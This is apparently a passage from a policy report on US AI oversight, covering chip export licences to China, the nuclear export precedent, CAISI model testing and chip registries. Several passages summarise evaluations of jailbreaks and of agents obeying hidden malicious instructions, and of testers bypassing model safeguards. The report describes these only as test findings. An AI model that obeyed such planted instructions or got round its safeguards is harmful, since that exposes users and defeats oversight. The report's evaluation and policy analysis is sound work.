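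None of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Commerce told critics it was following its January 2026 rule, which had also added security requirements. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the department had carried out any serious security review. The published figures can't settle that question because they show only what BIS approved, not how it reached its decisions.

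An independent export regulator might have refused some of these licences, but chip sales to China are part of foreign policy, where a president has the best claim to decide. He can already override the NRC on nuclear exports. The secrecy is harder to defend. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* explains that licensing records are normally confidential. These became public only because Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release them on 19 November, six months after the last approvals they cover. If BIS had been required to publish its larger approvals with reasons, Congress could have questioned them while there was still time to object.

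The Megaspeed case involves a more serious allegation, but the evidence is weaker. Commerce suspected Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, of smuggling. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted its agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The timing doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the transfer, and investigators may hand a case to prosecutors because they take it seriously. Members of Congress criticised Lutnick for not acting against Megaspeed sooner. House Democrats have also opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions, but this remains an allegation.

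Protecting the head of BIS from removal would not have answered these questions. A statute could require officials to log every contact with a company under investigation and to record why they transferred or closed a case. An inspector general could then check whether the lawyers' call had affected the case.

### Influence from the companies

William Humphrey, the commissioner whose dismissal led to the 1935 decision, illustrates why protection from the president doesn't guarantee independence from industry. Gorsuch recounts that Humphrey got his seat mainly through party loyalty, and perhaps through close ties to lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. The statute entitled him to stay for seven years. Today a president could dismiss a commissioner for being too close to AI developers or too strict with them.

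AI developers would have influence over any safety regulator because it would need their staff, their information and probably their money. Most people who have trained frontier models work for the companies that make them, and some of those hired by a regulator will expect to go back. Thomas would also have the regulator borrow employees from member companies for the committees that draft rules. They would bring recent knowledge, but an engineer who returns to a developer in a year has reason not to write a rule that would delay that company's next model. Borrowed staff should therefore explain methods and help design tests, while permanent staff set the pass mark and examine the companies.

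An AI regulator would find it hard to replace the information it gets from developers. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX aircraft. Two Boeing pilots misled the agency about software that could push the plane's nose down, so the agency left the software out of its report on pilot training. After two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing admitted the deception in a 2021 settlement. An AI regulator that sees only the tests a developer chooses to share could be misled in the same way. It needs direct access to models and internal records, its own computing power to repeat tests, and protected channels for employees to disclose false reports.

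Fees give companies leverage over a regulator when a few of them pay most of its budget. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, received between 12% and 15% of its fees from one bank, Washington Mutual. The bank collapsed in 2008 after years of lenient supervision, and Congress abolished the office two years later. Savings banks could also switch to another regulator, which made the office more eager to keep them. If ten AI developers shared a regulator's costs, each would have almost as much leverage. Congress should make the fees compulsory and leave developers no choice of regulator. A levy on computing power would spread the cost only somewhat more widely, because the largest cloud companies also develop frontier models or own shares in companies that do.

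A self-regulatory organisation is more exposed to these pressures. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms with many different interests, while an AI body might have ten. Thomas argues that rivals want each other examined, which is plausible when a rule hurts one company more than the rest, but less so when it would slow them all down. He would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. But a new independent member would need majority support from each group. With ten industry governors, a candidate would need six of their votes, so five could block anyone they considered too strict. Congress should drop that veto and let the independent members choose their successors, subject to the supervisor's objection.

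### How much of the argument is left

Since June 2026, supporters of a new commission can no longer say that its members would be able to refuse a licence against the president's wishes and keep their jobs, which was the strongest form of the independence argument. A five-member commission is therefore hard to justify on grounds of independence, because a single administrator would be about as exposed to pressure from the president and could decide faster.

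The remaining protections are still worth having, and BIS lacks several of the most important ones. Its licensing decisions are normally secret, and the courts rarely review them. But Congress could require published reasons, court review and compulsory fees for a safety office inside Commerce as easily as for a new agency, as long as the office worked under its own statute rather than ECRA. Only the technical board ought to be a separate institution, and it would need access to models and test results rather than control of chips.

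## The nuclear precedent: separate agencies for exports and domestic licences

Several American agencies have shared authority over nuclear technology for half a century, which makes nuclear law the obvious model for splitting compute oversight between the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and a safety regulator. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both domestic power plants and exports of reactors and fuel, so nuclear law does not put exports in one agency and safety in another.

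### What Congress separated in 1974

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed the plants. Critics thought an agency responsible for promoting an industry would not regulate it strictly. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave its licensing work, including export licences, to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research and promotion went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

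So Congress was separating promotion from regulation. The same reasoning counts against leaving AI safety with the Commerce Department, which promotes sales of American AI abroad while its bureau BIS restricts some of them. But the separation was never complete. The Energy Department still promotes nuclear trade and also decides which companies may share reactor technology with foreigners.

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 using materials from its civilian facilities, according to GAO. Congress then tightened export controls with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which set the procedure still in use. GAO's *Nuclear Commerce* (2014) lists four agencies that share oversight of nuclear exports. The NRC licenses exports of reactors, their main components and nuclear material under Part 110 of the federal energy regulations, and the Energy Department authorises transfers of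 technology and assistance under Part 810. BIS controls dual-use items such as turbines and machine tools. The State Department controls military items, negotiates cooperation agreements with other countries, and gives the NRC the executive branch's view of proposed exports.

### One reactor sale, four agencies

The NRC cannot license the export of an American power reactor until the United States and the buyer's country have a cooperation agreement. The State Department negotiates the agreement with the Energy Department's concurrence, and the other country promises to use what it buys only for peaceful purposes and to accept international inspections. Congress then has about 90 days in session to block the agreement by passing a law. The process can take years, but one agreement covers many sales.

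The company will want to show the buyer technical details before it bids. For some countries Energy gives a general authorisation, and the company only has to report what it shared. For others it must apply under Part 810. Energy's staff analyse the application and send it to State, the NRC, Commerce and Defense. State has to concur, but Energy only has to consult the other three. State won't concur until the buyer's government has given written assurances about how it will use the technology. The Secretary of Energy then decides whether the transfer would harm American interests. The 15 authorisations Energy approved in fiscal 2020 took an average of nine months from the date it had all the necessary information (Department of Energy, 2021).

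Once it has a contract, the company applies to the NRC for a licence to export the reactor and its first load of fuel. The U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures* gives the Secretary of State 60 days, which he can extend, to gather the views of the other departments and report whether the export would be "inimical to the common defense and security". If he reports that it would be, the NRC cannot issue the licence. Otherwise the commission makes its own finding on whether the export meets the criteria in the statute. If the commission takes more than 60 days, it must explain the delay to the applicant in writing. If it still hasn't decided after 120 days, the president can usually authorise the export.

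When the commission reviews a reactor export, it mainly checks promises about nuclear weapons and does not assess whether the reactor will be safe where it is built. When Westinghouse sold a reactor to the Philippines, environmental groups argued that the NRC should have studied the danger to local people and to 32,000 American military personnel nearby. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the licence anyway, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981).

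The turbines and generators may need BIS licences as well. For dual-use items that matter for nuclear explosives, the U.S. Code requires Commerce to consult State, Energy, Defense and the NRC first.

| Step | Agency in charge | Main question | Who else takes part | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement | State | Will the country accept inspections and limits on use? | Energy must concur; Congress can block it | Often years |
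| Design information | Energy | Would the transfer harm American interests? | State must concur; Energy consults NRC, Commerce and Defense | Nine months on average in fiscal 2020 |
| Reactor and fuel | NRC | Does the export meet the statute's criteria? | State must first report a favourable executive branch judgment | 60 days for State and 60 for the NRC, if neither overruns |
| Turbines and generators | BIS | Could the buyer divert them to weapons work? | State, Energy, Defense and the NRC advise on sensitive items | 38 days on average for all BIS licences in fiscal 2023 |

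If Energy and the NRC act one after the other and keep to these times, the company waits about 13 months, not counting time spent on the agreement. Once the reactor is abroad, the NRC's authority ends. Energy then handles requests to do things such as reprocess the spent fuel, which would separate out its plutonium.

### Where the time goes

Energy aimed to finish each of the first two stages of a Part 810 review in 30 days. GAO examined all 89 authorisations that it granted between 2008 and 2013 and found that it had missed the first target 80 times and the second 85 times. The median was 71 days for the initial review, 105 for the review by other agencies and 125 for the final decision. Energy approved every application it decided in those years, so the reviews delayed transfers but did not stop any. (They did produce conditions, and companies may not have bothered to apply for transfers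 they expected Energy to refuse.)

State was the slowest of the outside reviewers, mostly because it was waiting for foreign governments. An application to send a computer program to a Chinese university took 645 days at this stage because China was slow to give its assurances. Another application, to send fuel specifications to Russia, stalled after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. Some delays affected staff in the United States, because Part 810 also covers foreigners who work with American nuclear technology there. An Indian engineer at an American plant needed an authorisation to do the full job. It took 14 months to process, and the engineer left before Energy granted it. A foreign engineer at an AI developer could face a similar delay if Congress applied the same kind of procedure to model weights.

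The Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* put the average processing time at almost 400 days, up from 130 in the 1990s. The institute lobbies for the industry, but the Department of Energy's own figures also indicate long processing times. The department said that by 2020 it had nearly halved processing times since 2016, which implies a 2016 average of almost 18 months. The institute also claims, in *Export Control Reform*, that competing supplier countries take between five weeks and three months.

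Independent review by the NRC added much less delay, at least in the early years. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) found that 121 export applications had been waiting more than 60 days in November 1980. The executive branch still had 99 of them, and only nine were clearly waiting for the NRC. The other 13 were special cases. The State Department replied that many of the applications it held were incomplete because foreign governments had not sent assurances. Still, these figures suggest that a second agency need not slow exports much if it has its own deadline and starts work before the first has finished.

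### Gaps between the agencies

Dividing oversight between agencies also produced inconsistent rules. In 1981 a private company could send up to 100 kilograms of uranium a year to any one country without a government review, while the Department of Energy had to review and publish every export of its own. GAO recommended giving the NRC authority over all exports of nuclear material because it saw no good reason for two procedures.

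A more serious inconsistency was between the standards for exporting nuclear knowledge and those for exporting hardware. GAO's *DOE's Control Over Nuclear Technology Exports* (1986) found that Energy weighed six factors before approving a technology transfer. Four resembled the NRC's standards. The other two were whether the buyer could get the technology elsewhere and what the United States would gain politically and economically. Energy might therefore have let a country learn how to build a reactor that the NRC would not have let it buy. If BIS controlled chips and a safety regulator controlled model weights, Congress would need to give them compatible standards to avoid the same problem.

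Companies also had trouble finding out what Part 810 covered. The NRC publishes a list of examples of the reactor equipment it controls, but in 2014 Energy had no written guidance and did not record all of its answers to companies' questions. One company spent two years getting permission to disclose information for a marketing pitch. Another company's representative told GAO that it could be safer not to ask, because Energy would struggle to punish a company for breaking an unwritten rule. According to the National Law Review, Energy's 2015 revision of Part 810 was the first major one since 1986.

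### The Tarapur refusal

In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license fuel exports for India's Tarapur power station, and President Carter overrode it. The case is the best available evidence of how much a safety regulator's refusal matters when the president disagrees.

The United States agreed in 1963 to supply all the fuel for the two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. The 1978 Act required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections of all their peaceful nuclear facilities, not just those that used American fuel. India refused. The Act allowed a grace period until 10 March 1980, and the State Department and the commission disagreed about whether two applications, each for a year's fuel, fell within it. State argued that they did, because the exporter had filed them before the September 1979 cutoff and planned to make the first shipments before the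 March deadline. The commission replied that Congress had wanted a strict deadline. On State's reading, an old application could escape the rule even if the executive branch took years to review it.

On 16 May 1980 the commission declined to license the fuel and five sets of spare parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) records a vote of 4–0, and the fifth commissioner, who was absent, would have agreed. The commissioners could not make the findings the law required, and they left the policy to the president. The order said that their decision was not "a recommendation one way or the other". One of them, Victor Gilinsky, complained in a separate opinion that the State Department had already told the commission that the president was prepared to authorise the fuel himself if it refused.

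Carter approved the fuel export to India on 19 June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), he told Congress that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken the 1963 agreement. India might then consider itself free to reprocess the American fuel it had already used. Gilinsky put that at 200 tons, from which India could separate more than a ton of plutonium. Carter also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Gilinsky had argued that an exception for India would lead other countries to ask for one, and that the matter was not urgent because India had enough fuel to run the reactors until 1983.

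Congress could stop the shipment only if both chambers voted against it. The House did, by 298 to 98, but on 24 September the Senate let it go ahead by 48 to 46, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to press reports quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The override delayed the end of American supply by about two years. India's foreign minister told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1982), that the United States could not keep supplying the fuel and had proposed in July that France take over.

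The commission's refusal therefore only delayed final approval, by 131 days, but it forced the president to explain himself in public and win a vote that he nearly lost. BIS faced no such requirements when it approved the sale of almost 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers under confidential licences.

A refusal by the commissioners would do less to stop an export today. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a resolution that the president cannot veto. To block an export like Tarapur's, Congress would have to pass a law, which would need two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoed it. Since the Court's June 2026 ruling on removals, the president can probably also replace the commissioners instead of overruling them, and so avoid the accountability that the override procedure creates.

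This override covers only exports, and no provision lets the president grant a domestic reactor licence that the NRC has refused. He may be able to bypass the commission, however. E&E News' *White House weighs NRC overhaul* reported on draft orders from the Trump administration that would let the Secretary of Energy approve advanced reactor designs. The government has since ordered the NRC to make sweeping changes to its licensing rules, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which warns that the changes must not undermine public confidence in the commission's independence. If the Energy Department becomes a second route to a reactor licence, one agency will again both promote nuclear power and license plants, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

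### Whether a safety regulator should license exports

The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant recommended relieving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of its duties unrelated to safety. In February 1980 the NRC's chairman, speaking for three of its five members, asked the White House to move export licensing to an executive agency, saying it took up too much of the commissioners' time. The NRC's *Task V.B* confirms that the agency considered the transfer prudent, but Congress never enacted it.

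GAO doubted that exports were distracting the NRC from safety. The export office had only 15 of the NRC's roughly 3,300 employees. The commissioners were also leaving more cases to that office, and the share of major exports they reviewed themselves fell from 60% in the first year under the Act to 36% in the third. Other critics said that an independent body should not make foreign policy and that the NRC lacked expertise in nuclear weapons. GAO replied that the president could already override the commission, and that the commission's review made it harder to sacrifice long-term goals for short-term political ones.

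Both sides have a point, but the Tarapur order suggests that the role can be narrow enough to suit a safety regulator. The commissioners compared the application with criteria that Congress had written and left other questions, such as the value of India's friendship, to the president.

### How far the model fits chips

The table compares nuclear power with AI compute, task by task.

| Task | Nuclear power | AI compute at the end of 2026 |
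|---|---|---|
| License the activity at home | NRC | No agency |
| License exports of the main hardware | NRC, after a favourable judgment from the executive branch | BIS, with review by Defense, State and Energy |
| Control transfers of know-how | Energy | BIS, which has dropped its rule on model weights |
| Control supporting equipment | BIS | BIS |
| Negotiate terms with the buyer's country | State, with review by Congress | No general requirement |
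| Overrule a refused export | The president, by a published order that Congress reviews | The president, by instructing BIS |

If Congress copied this division exactly, the AI safety regulator would license chip exports and BIS would keep authority only over the supporting equipment. None of the main proposals goes that far, and the number of applications is a good reason not to do so. The NRC issued or amended roughly 500 to 700 export licences a year around 1980, and the Department of Energy now authorises about 15 technology transfers a year. BIS handles tens of thousands of applications a year, though many have nothing to do with chips.

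Congress could instead require the safety regulator's approval for only the largest shipments. About 32,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the regulator had reviewed only orders of at least that size, the 880,000 chips approved for China would have required at most 27 reviews. Buyers could split their orders to stay below the limit, so the regulator would have to add up each buyer's purchases.

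Uranium is also much easier to control than chips. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contained 2% to 4% in 1980, and some research reactors used fuel with over 90%, which is suitable for bombs. An inspector can measure the difference in a sample, but can't tell by measuring a chip whether its owner will train a translation program or a model that helps design pathogens, because the same chip can train both.

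Reactors also need new fuel regularly, so a supplier keeps some influence over the buyer for decades. The United States could still withhold fuel from India years after it had sold the reactors. A chip needs no refuelling, so the seller loses most of its influence once the chip is delivered. Rented computing power is closer to nuclear fuel, because the owner can cut off a customer at any time. A licence for renting chips can therefore remain useful for longer than a licence for selling them.

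Computing also changes faster than nuclear technology. GAO's *Controlling Exports of Dual Use Nuclear Related Equipment* (1983) singled out computers as a problem because manufacturers kept developing new types that a buyer could adapt for weapons work. Nuclear technology changed slowly enough that Energy made few changes to Part 810 for 29 years. Training compute for the largest runs doubles every six months, so it grows almost threefold in nine months, the time one Part 810 review took in 2020.

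The precedent is weakest as a guide to domestic authority. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned all the material that could fuel a reactor or a bomb. Congress let companies build reactors under licence in 1954 and own the fuel from 1964. Each step gave companies a new freedom, and they accepted licensing in return. AI developers already own their chips and train models without asking permission, so a licensing law would take away a freedom they already use. They would have more reason to fight the law in Congress and the courts than the first reactor companies did. The law would also need a transition period for sites already in operation, which the first reactor laws did not have to provide for private companies.

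## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a link between testing and export controls

The Commerce Department already includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls chip exports. Together they could do some of a safety regulator's work if CAISI examined models and BIS acted on the results. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described roughly this arrangement to Congress in July 2026 when he defended the letter restricting Anthropic's models, though the public record only partly supports his account.

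### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and put it in NIST, which mostly writes voluntary technical standards. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and, according to NIST, told the centre to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems.

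The centre's role also includes promoting AI. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas in March, and the first two were spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. The others were tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. NIST did not mention systems that escape their developers' control in any of the five, although Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, heads the centre's work on AI safety.

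In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers sometimes supply a version with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Some testing can be classified, and a task force brings in specialists from other agencies. But the testing is voluntary, and no law requires anyone to act on the findings.

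Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. BIS has asked for 30 times that amount for 2027. The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer also notes that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found fewer vulnerabilities, though it may have reported classified findings that the companies could not publish.

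The centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns held the post for four days in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST has been filling in since.

### What the tests tell security officials

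CAISI's best-known publications are its evaluations of Chinese models, which the Trump administration ordered in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. That September, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

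NIST lists a later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions another of GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai. These results can help the government decide which models its agencies should buy. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement.

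The more useful test result for BIS is how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. A widening gap would be some evidence that chip controls are working, and a shrinking one would be a reason to look for smuggled or rented chips. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of the apparent Chinese progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the gap could close even if the chip controls were working, and tightening them might be the wrong response. Tests don't show how a developer achieved a model's capabilities, so BIS would have to combine the results with evidence about chips and distillation.

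Outsiders can no longer check much of this work. Hsiao relays a report that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on leading models (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). The centre's partners can still publish. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, and tested about 30 models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

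Before BIS can use a score of 67% to decide whether to require a licence, somebody has to judge how much help with dangerous chemistry is too much, and how much of that help a user could get from a textbook anyway.

### How a test could lead to a control

Suppose a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model trained at the 120,000-chip site. The testers first run it without safeguards to measure its abilities, then with safeguards to see how hard they are to bypass. They find that the model can write working attacks on previously unknown software flaws, and that a skilled person can bypass the safeguards on this ability in two days. CAISI sends these findings to BIS.

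The law does not let BIS restrict a model just for being dangerous, so BIS then has to decide whether there is another ground for control. It might ask whether a foreign intelligence service is likely to get access to the model, or whether the model fits a technical description on the control list. If either is true, BIS can require a licence for foreign access. Once the developer has improved the safeguards, CAISI tests them again and BIS can lift the restriction.

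A foreign model needs different treatment. BIS can't recall weights that a Chinese company has already published, but it can slow the company's next model by blocking chip exports to the company or to data centres that rent to it.

### What CAISI did in June 2026

The table shows what is publicly known about CAISI's part in the Anthropic case.

| Time | Event | What is known about CAISI |
|---|---|---|
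| Weeks before 9 June | The US government, the British institute and private testers attack Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic mentioned the US government but not CAISI by name |
| Days before the letter | Officials discuss the risk | CAISI seems to have tested the model, and Fall was reportedly briefed, according to Transformer |
| 12 June | Lutnick restricts both models | No published finding |
| The following Monday | Technical meetings begin | Fall meets Anthropic and administration officials |
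| 26 June | Lutnick lets trusted partners use Mythos 5 | He cites "appropriate safeguards" but no evaluator, in the passage Reddie quotes |
| By 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls | CAISI has tested the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic |

At the July hearing, a member of Congress asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, but said of the letter, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of Commerce did assessments, and named CAISI. His answer identifies the office responsible for testing but doesn't establish that CAISI had found Fable 5 too dangerous for foreigners or had recommended the letter.

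Other accounts give the tests a smaller role. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Transformer describes a contest for influence among White House staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, business leaders and Lutnick, in which CAISI's evaluations seem to have mattered little. It cites a Politico list of officials who took part in the early discussions, which includes Kessler but not Fall.

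There is better evidence that CAISI helped end the restrictions. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company had an interest in announcing a favourable verdict, but inventing one would have been risky because Commerce could have denied it. However, in his withdrawal letter, quoted in *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*, Lutnick credits the evaluation of diversion risks to BIS. BIS may have relied on CAISI's tests, but nobody outside the government can tell how.

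If CAISI also thought the original safeguards were strong, as Anthropic claims, its results are hard to reconcile with an emergency order. The government may have had classified evidence that the safeguards were weak, or it may have worried about one narrow weakness in a generally strong system. A published summary of the tests would have let Congress tell whether either of these explained the order or whether the government had other reasons.

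### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a different process for testing new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. These agencies, none of which is part of the Commerce Department, also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

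The order's voluntary framework gives the government up to 30 days of early access to a covered model. The developer and officials together choose the trusted partners who get the model before the public. Companies that run power grids or banks, for example, then have time to repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model to find them.

OpenAI followed a version of this process on June 26, the day Lutnick relaxed the order on Mythos 5. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Both companies' releases were limited in similar ways, although only Anthropic had received an export-control order. A request can evidently achieve much the same result as an order when the developer agrees, and a developer may agree more readily after seeing a competitor receive an order.

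The agencies finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with other governments.

CAISI's place in this process is also uncertain. Transformer reported in July that CAISI would play a "crucial" role, but the White House left it off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a programme launched that month to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never be covered. CAISI would still need its own agreements to test such a model.

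### Whether the testers should work so close to BIS

A link inside Commerce would be quick to set up. The secretary can order BIS and CAISI to share data immediately, and an is-informed letter needs no approval from other departments. BIS would get model expertise it lacks, and CAISI's warnings would have consequences. Repeat tests would also give a company a clear way to get an order lifted, which seems to have been CAISI's most useful contribution in June.

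However, the secretary who supervises the testers also promotes exports. He could hide a bad test result before a big export deal, or exaggerate one to pressure a company. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department for this reason, Transformer reports. The move would separate testing from trade promotion, but CAISI would still answer to the president. According to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope CAISI will gain more influence and money.

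Developers may also share less if a test can lead to an export control. Testers learn the most from a version with reduced safeguards, which the company has to volunteer. A company that fears an order could hand over only the finished product, or wait until a few days before release. OpenMined, a nonprofit, is working with CAISI on ways to test models that their owners can't hand over. These methods protect trade secrets, but a bad result could still lead to an export control.

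So far the pressure has worked in the other direction. After the June order, Anthropic promised the government earlier access, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for their research. But it made these promises just after spending more than two weeks trying to get its models back online. A developer with a better relationship with the White House might conclude that it can safely refuse.

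American aviation deals with a similar problem by separating reports from punishment. Pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally may not use those reports against them unless they involve a crime or an accident. The government can't copy this completely for AI testing, because it could hardly ignore a model that is about to give thousands of people a dangerous ability. But it could publish the level of danger at which a test result goes to BIS and promise not to use lesser findings against the developer, so that companies would know what they risked by sharing.

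### When the testers run out of time

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require developers to get a CAISI evaluation before releasing the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

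The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would weaken as CAISI's workload grew. Disclosure and lawsuits might discipline developers in ordinary cases, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The institute suggests that Congress either fund the centre according to the number of evaluations or allow a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

The releases of June 2026 show how easily CAISI's workload could build up. Fable 5 came out 17 days before the limited release of GPT-5.6. If each developer had given CAISI the full 30 days, the two reviews would have overlapped for 13 days. CAISI would then have had to test Anthropic's new filter while finishing its review of GPT-5.6. The engineers BIS wants to hire cost $308,000 each. At that rate, $15 million would pay for fewer than 50 people, even if the centre spent nothing on computers.

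OpenAI has a fair reason to want a deadline, since an underfunded office could otherwise hold up every new model in the country. But automatic release makes the public bear all the risk when the government is late. A better rule would let CAISI extend its review once, for perhaps 30 days, if it explained in writing what remained to be tested. After that, it would have to ask a court for more time. Congress would also need to fund enough testers to make extensions rare.

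### What would make CAISI a regulator

The bills to write CAISI into law would mostly let it continue its present work. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee advanced in June, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million. It also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. A Senate bill described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* would create new testing tools but keep the standards voluntary. Permanent status would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but developers could still refuse tests or ignore the results.

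| | CAISI at the end of 2026 | OpenAI's plan | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | If the developer agrees | Required before the most capable models are released | Required, including for models used only inside the company |
| After a bad result | No set consequence | Developer publishes the findings and its response | Regulator can order changes or stop the model |
| After a missed deadline | No statutory deadline | Developer may release the model | One extension, then a court decides |
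| Foreign access | BIS may act | Not settled by the evaluation | BIS must answer the regulator's findings |

The main change would be to give CAISI its own statutory power to stop a model inside the United States. If CAISI could only refer dangerous models to BIS, the government would still have to present every domestic safety problem as a problem involving foreigners. Trahan's proposed Office of AI Security would have some of this power, since it could order developers to correct weaknesses.

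BIS would keep control over foreign access, but it should have to reply to a referral within a fixed period, such as 14 days, and explain any refusal to act. The regulator should publish its tests and the risk level that triggers an order so that companies can tell whether they are being treated like their competitors. It should leave out details that would help an attacker.

Even with these powers, CAISI would oversee models rather than compute. It learns about a model when the developer offers it for testing, usually after most of the training is over.

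## Coordinating chip registries and reporting duties between two authorities

A safety regulator would need records of chips and clusters to learn about a training run before most of it is over. BIS already collects some of these records to enforce export controls. If Congress left BIS in charge of chips and created a second authority for AI safety, both would ask many of the same companies for similar information. The United States had neither a chip registry nor a domestic reporting duty in December 2026, so Congress could still design the two together.

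### What each authority needs to know

An export-control bureau would ideally keep one entry per chip, with the serial number, owner, address and every resale, because it needs to know where each chip is. A safety regulator needs to know what somebody is doing with a large group of chips, so its record would have one entry per cluster or training run, with the site's capacity, the customer, the start date and the cumulative FLOP.

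The chip registry and the reporting duties cover many of the same sites and companies. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agent who finds smuggled chips in a data centre will want to know who trained what there, and an examiner at the regulator who suspects an unreported run will want to know how many chips the developer has bought. Neither can get this from the other's records unless both authorities use the same identifiers for sites and companies. Otherwise, BIS might record the chips' owner as the subsidiary that holds the lease, while the regulator lists the developer that uses the building.

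In 2008, financial regulators could not quickly add up what Lehman Brothers' many subsidiaries owed. They responded with the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for each company that links to a record of its parent. American derivatives rules have required it since 2012, and since 2018 European rules have barred investment firms from trading for corporate clients without one. The link to the parent would be useful for chip controls because the November 2026 rule on rented chips depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

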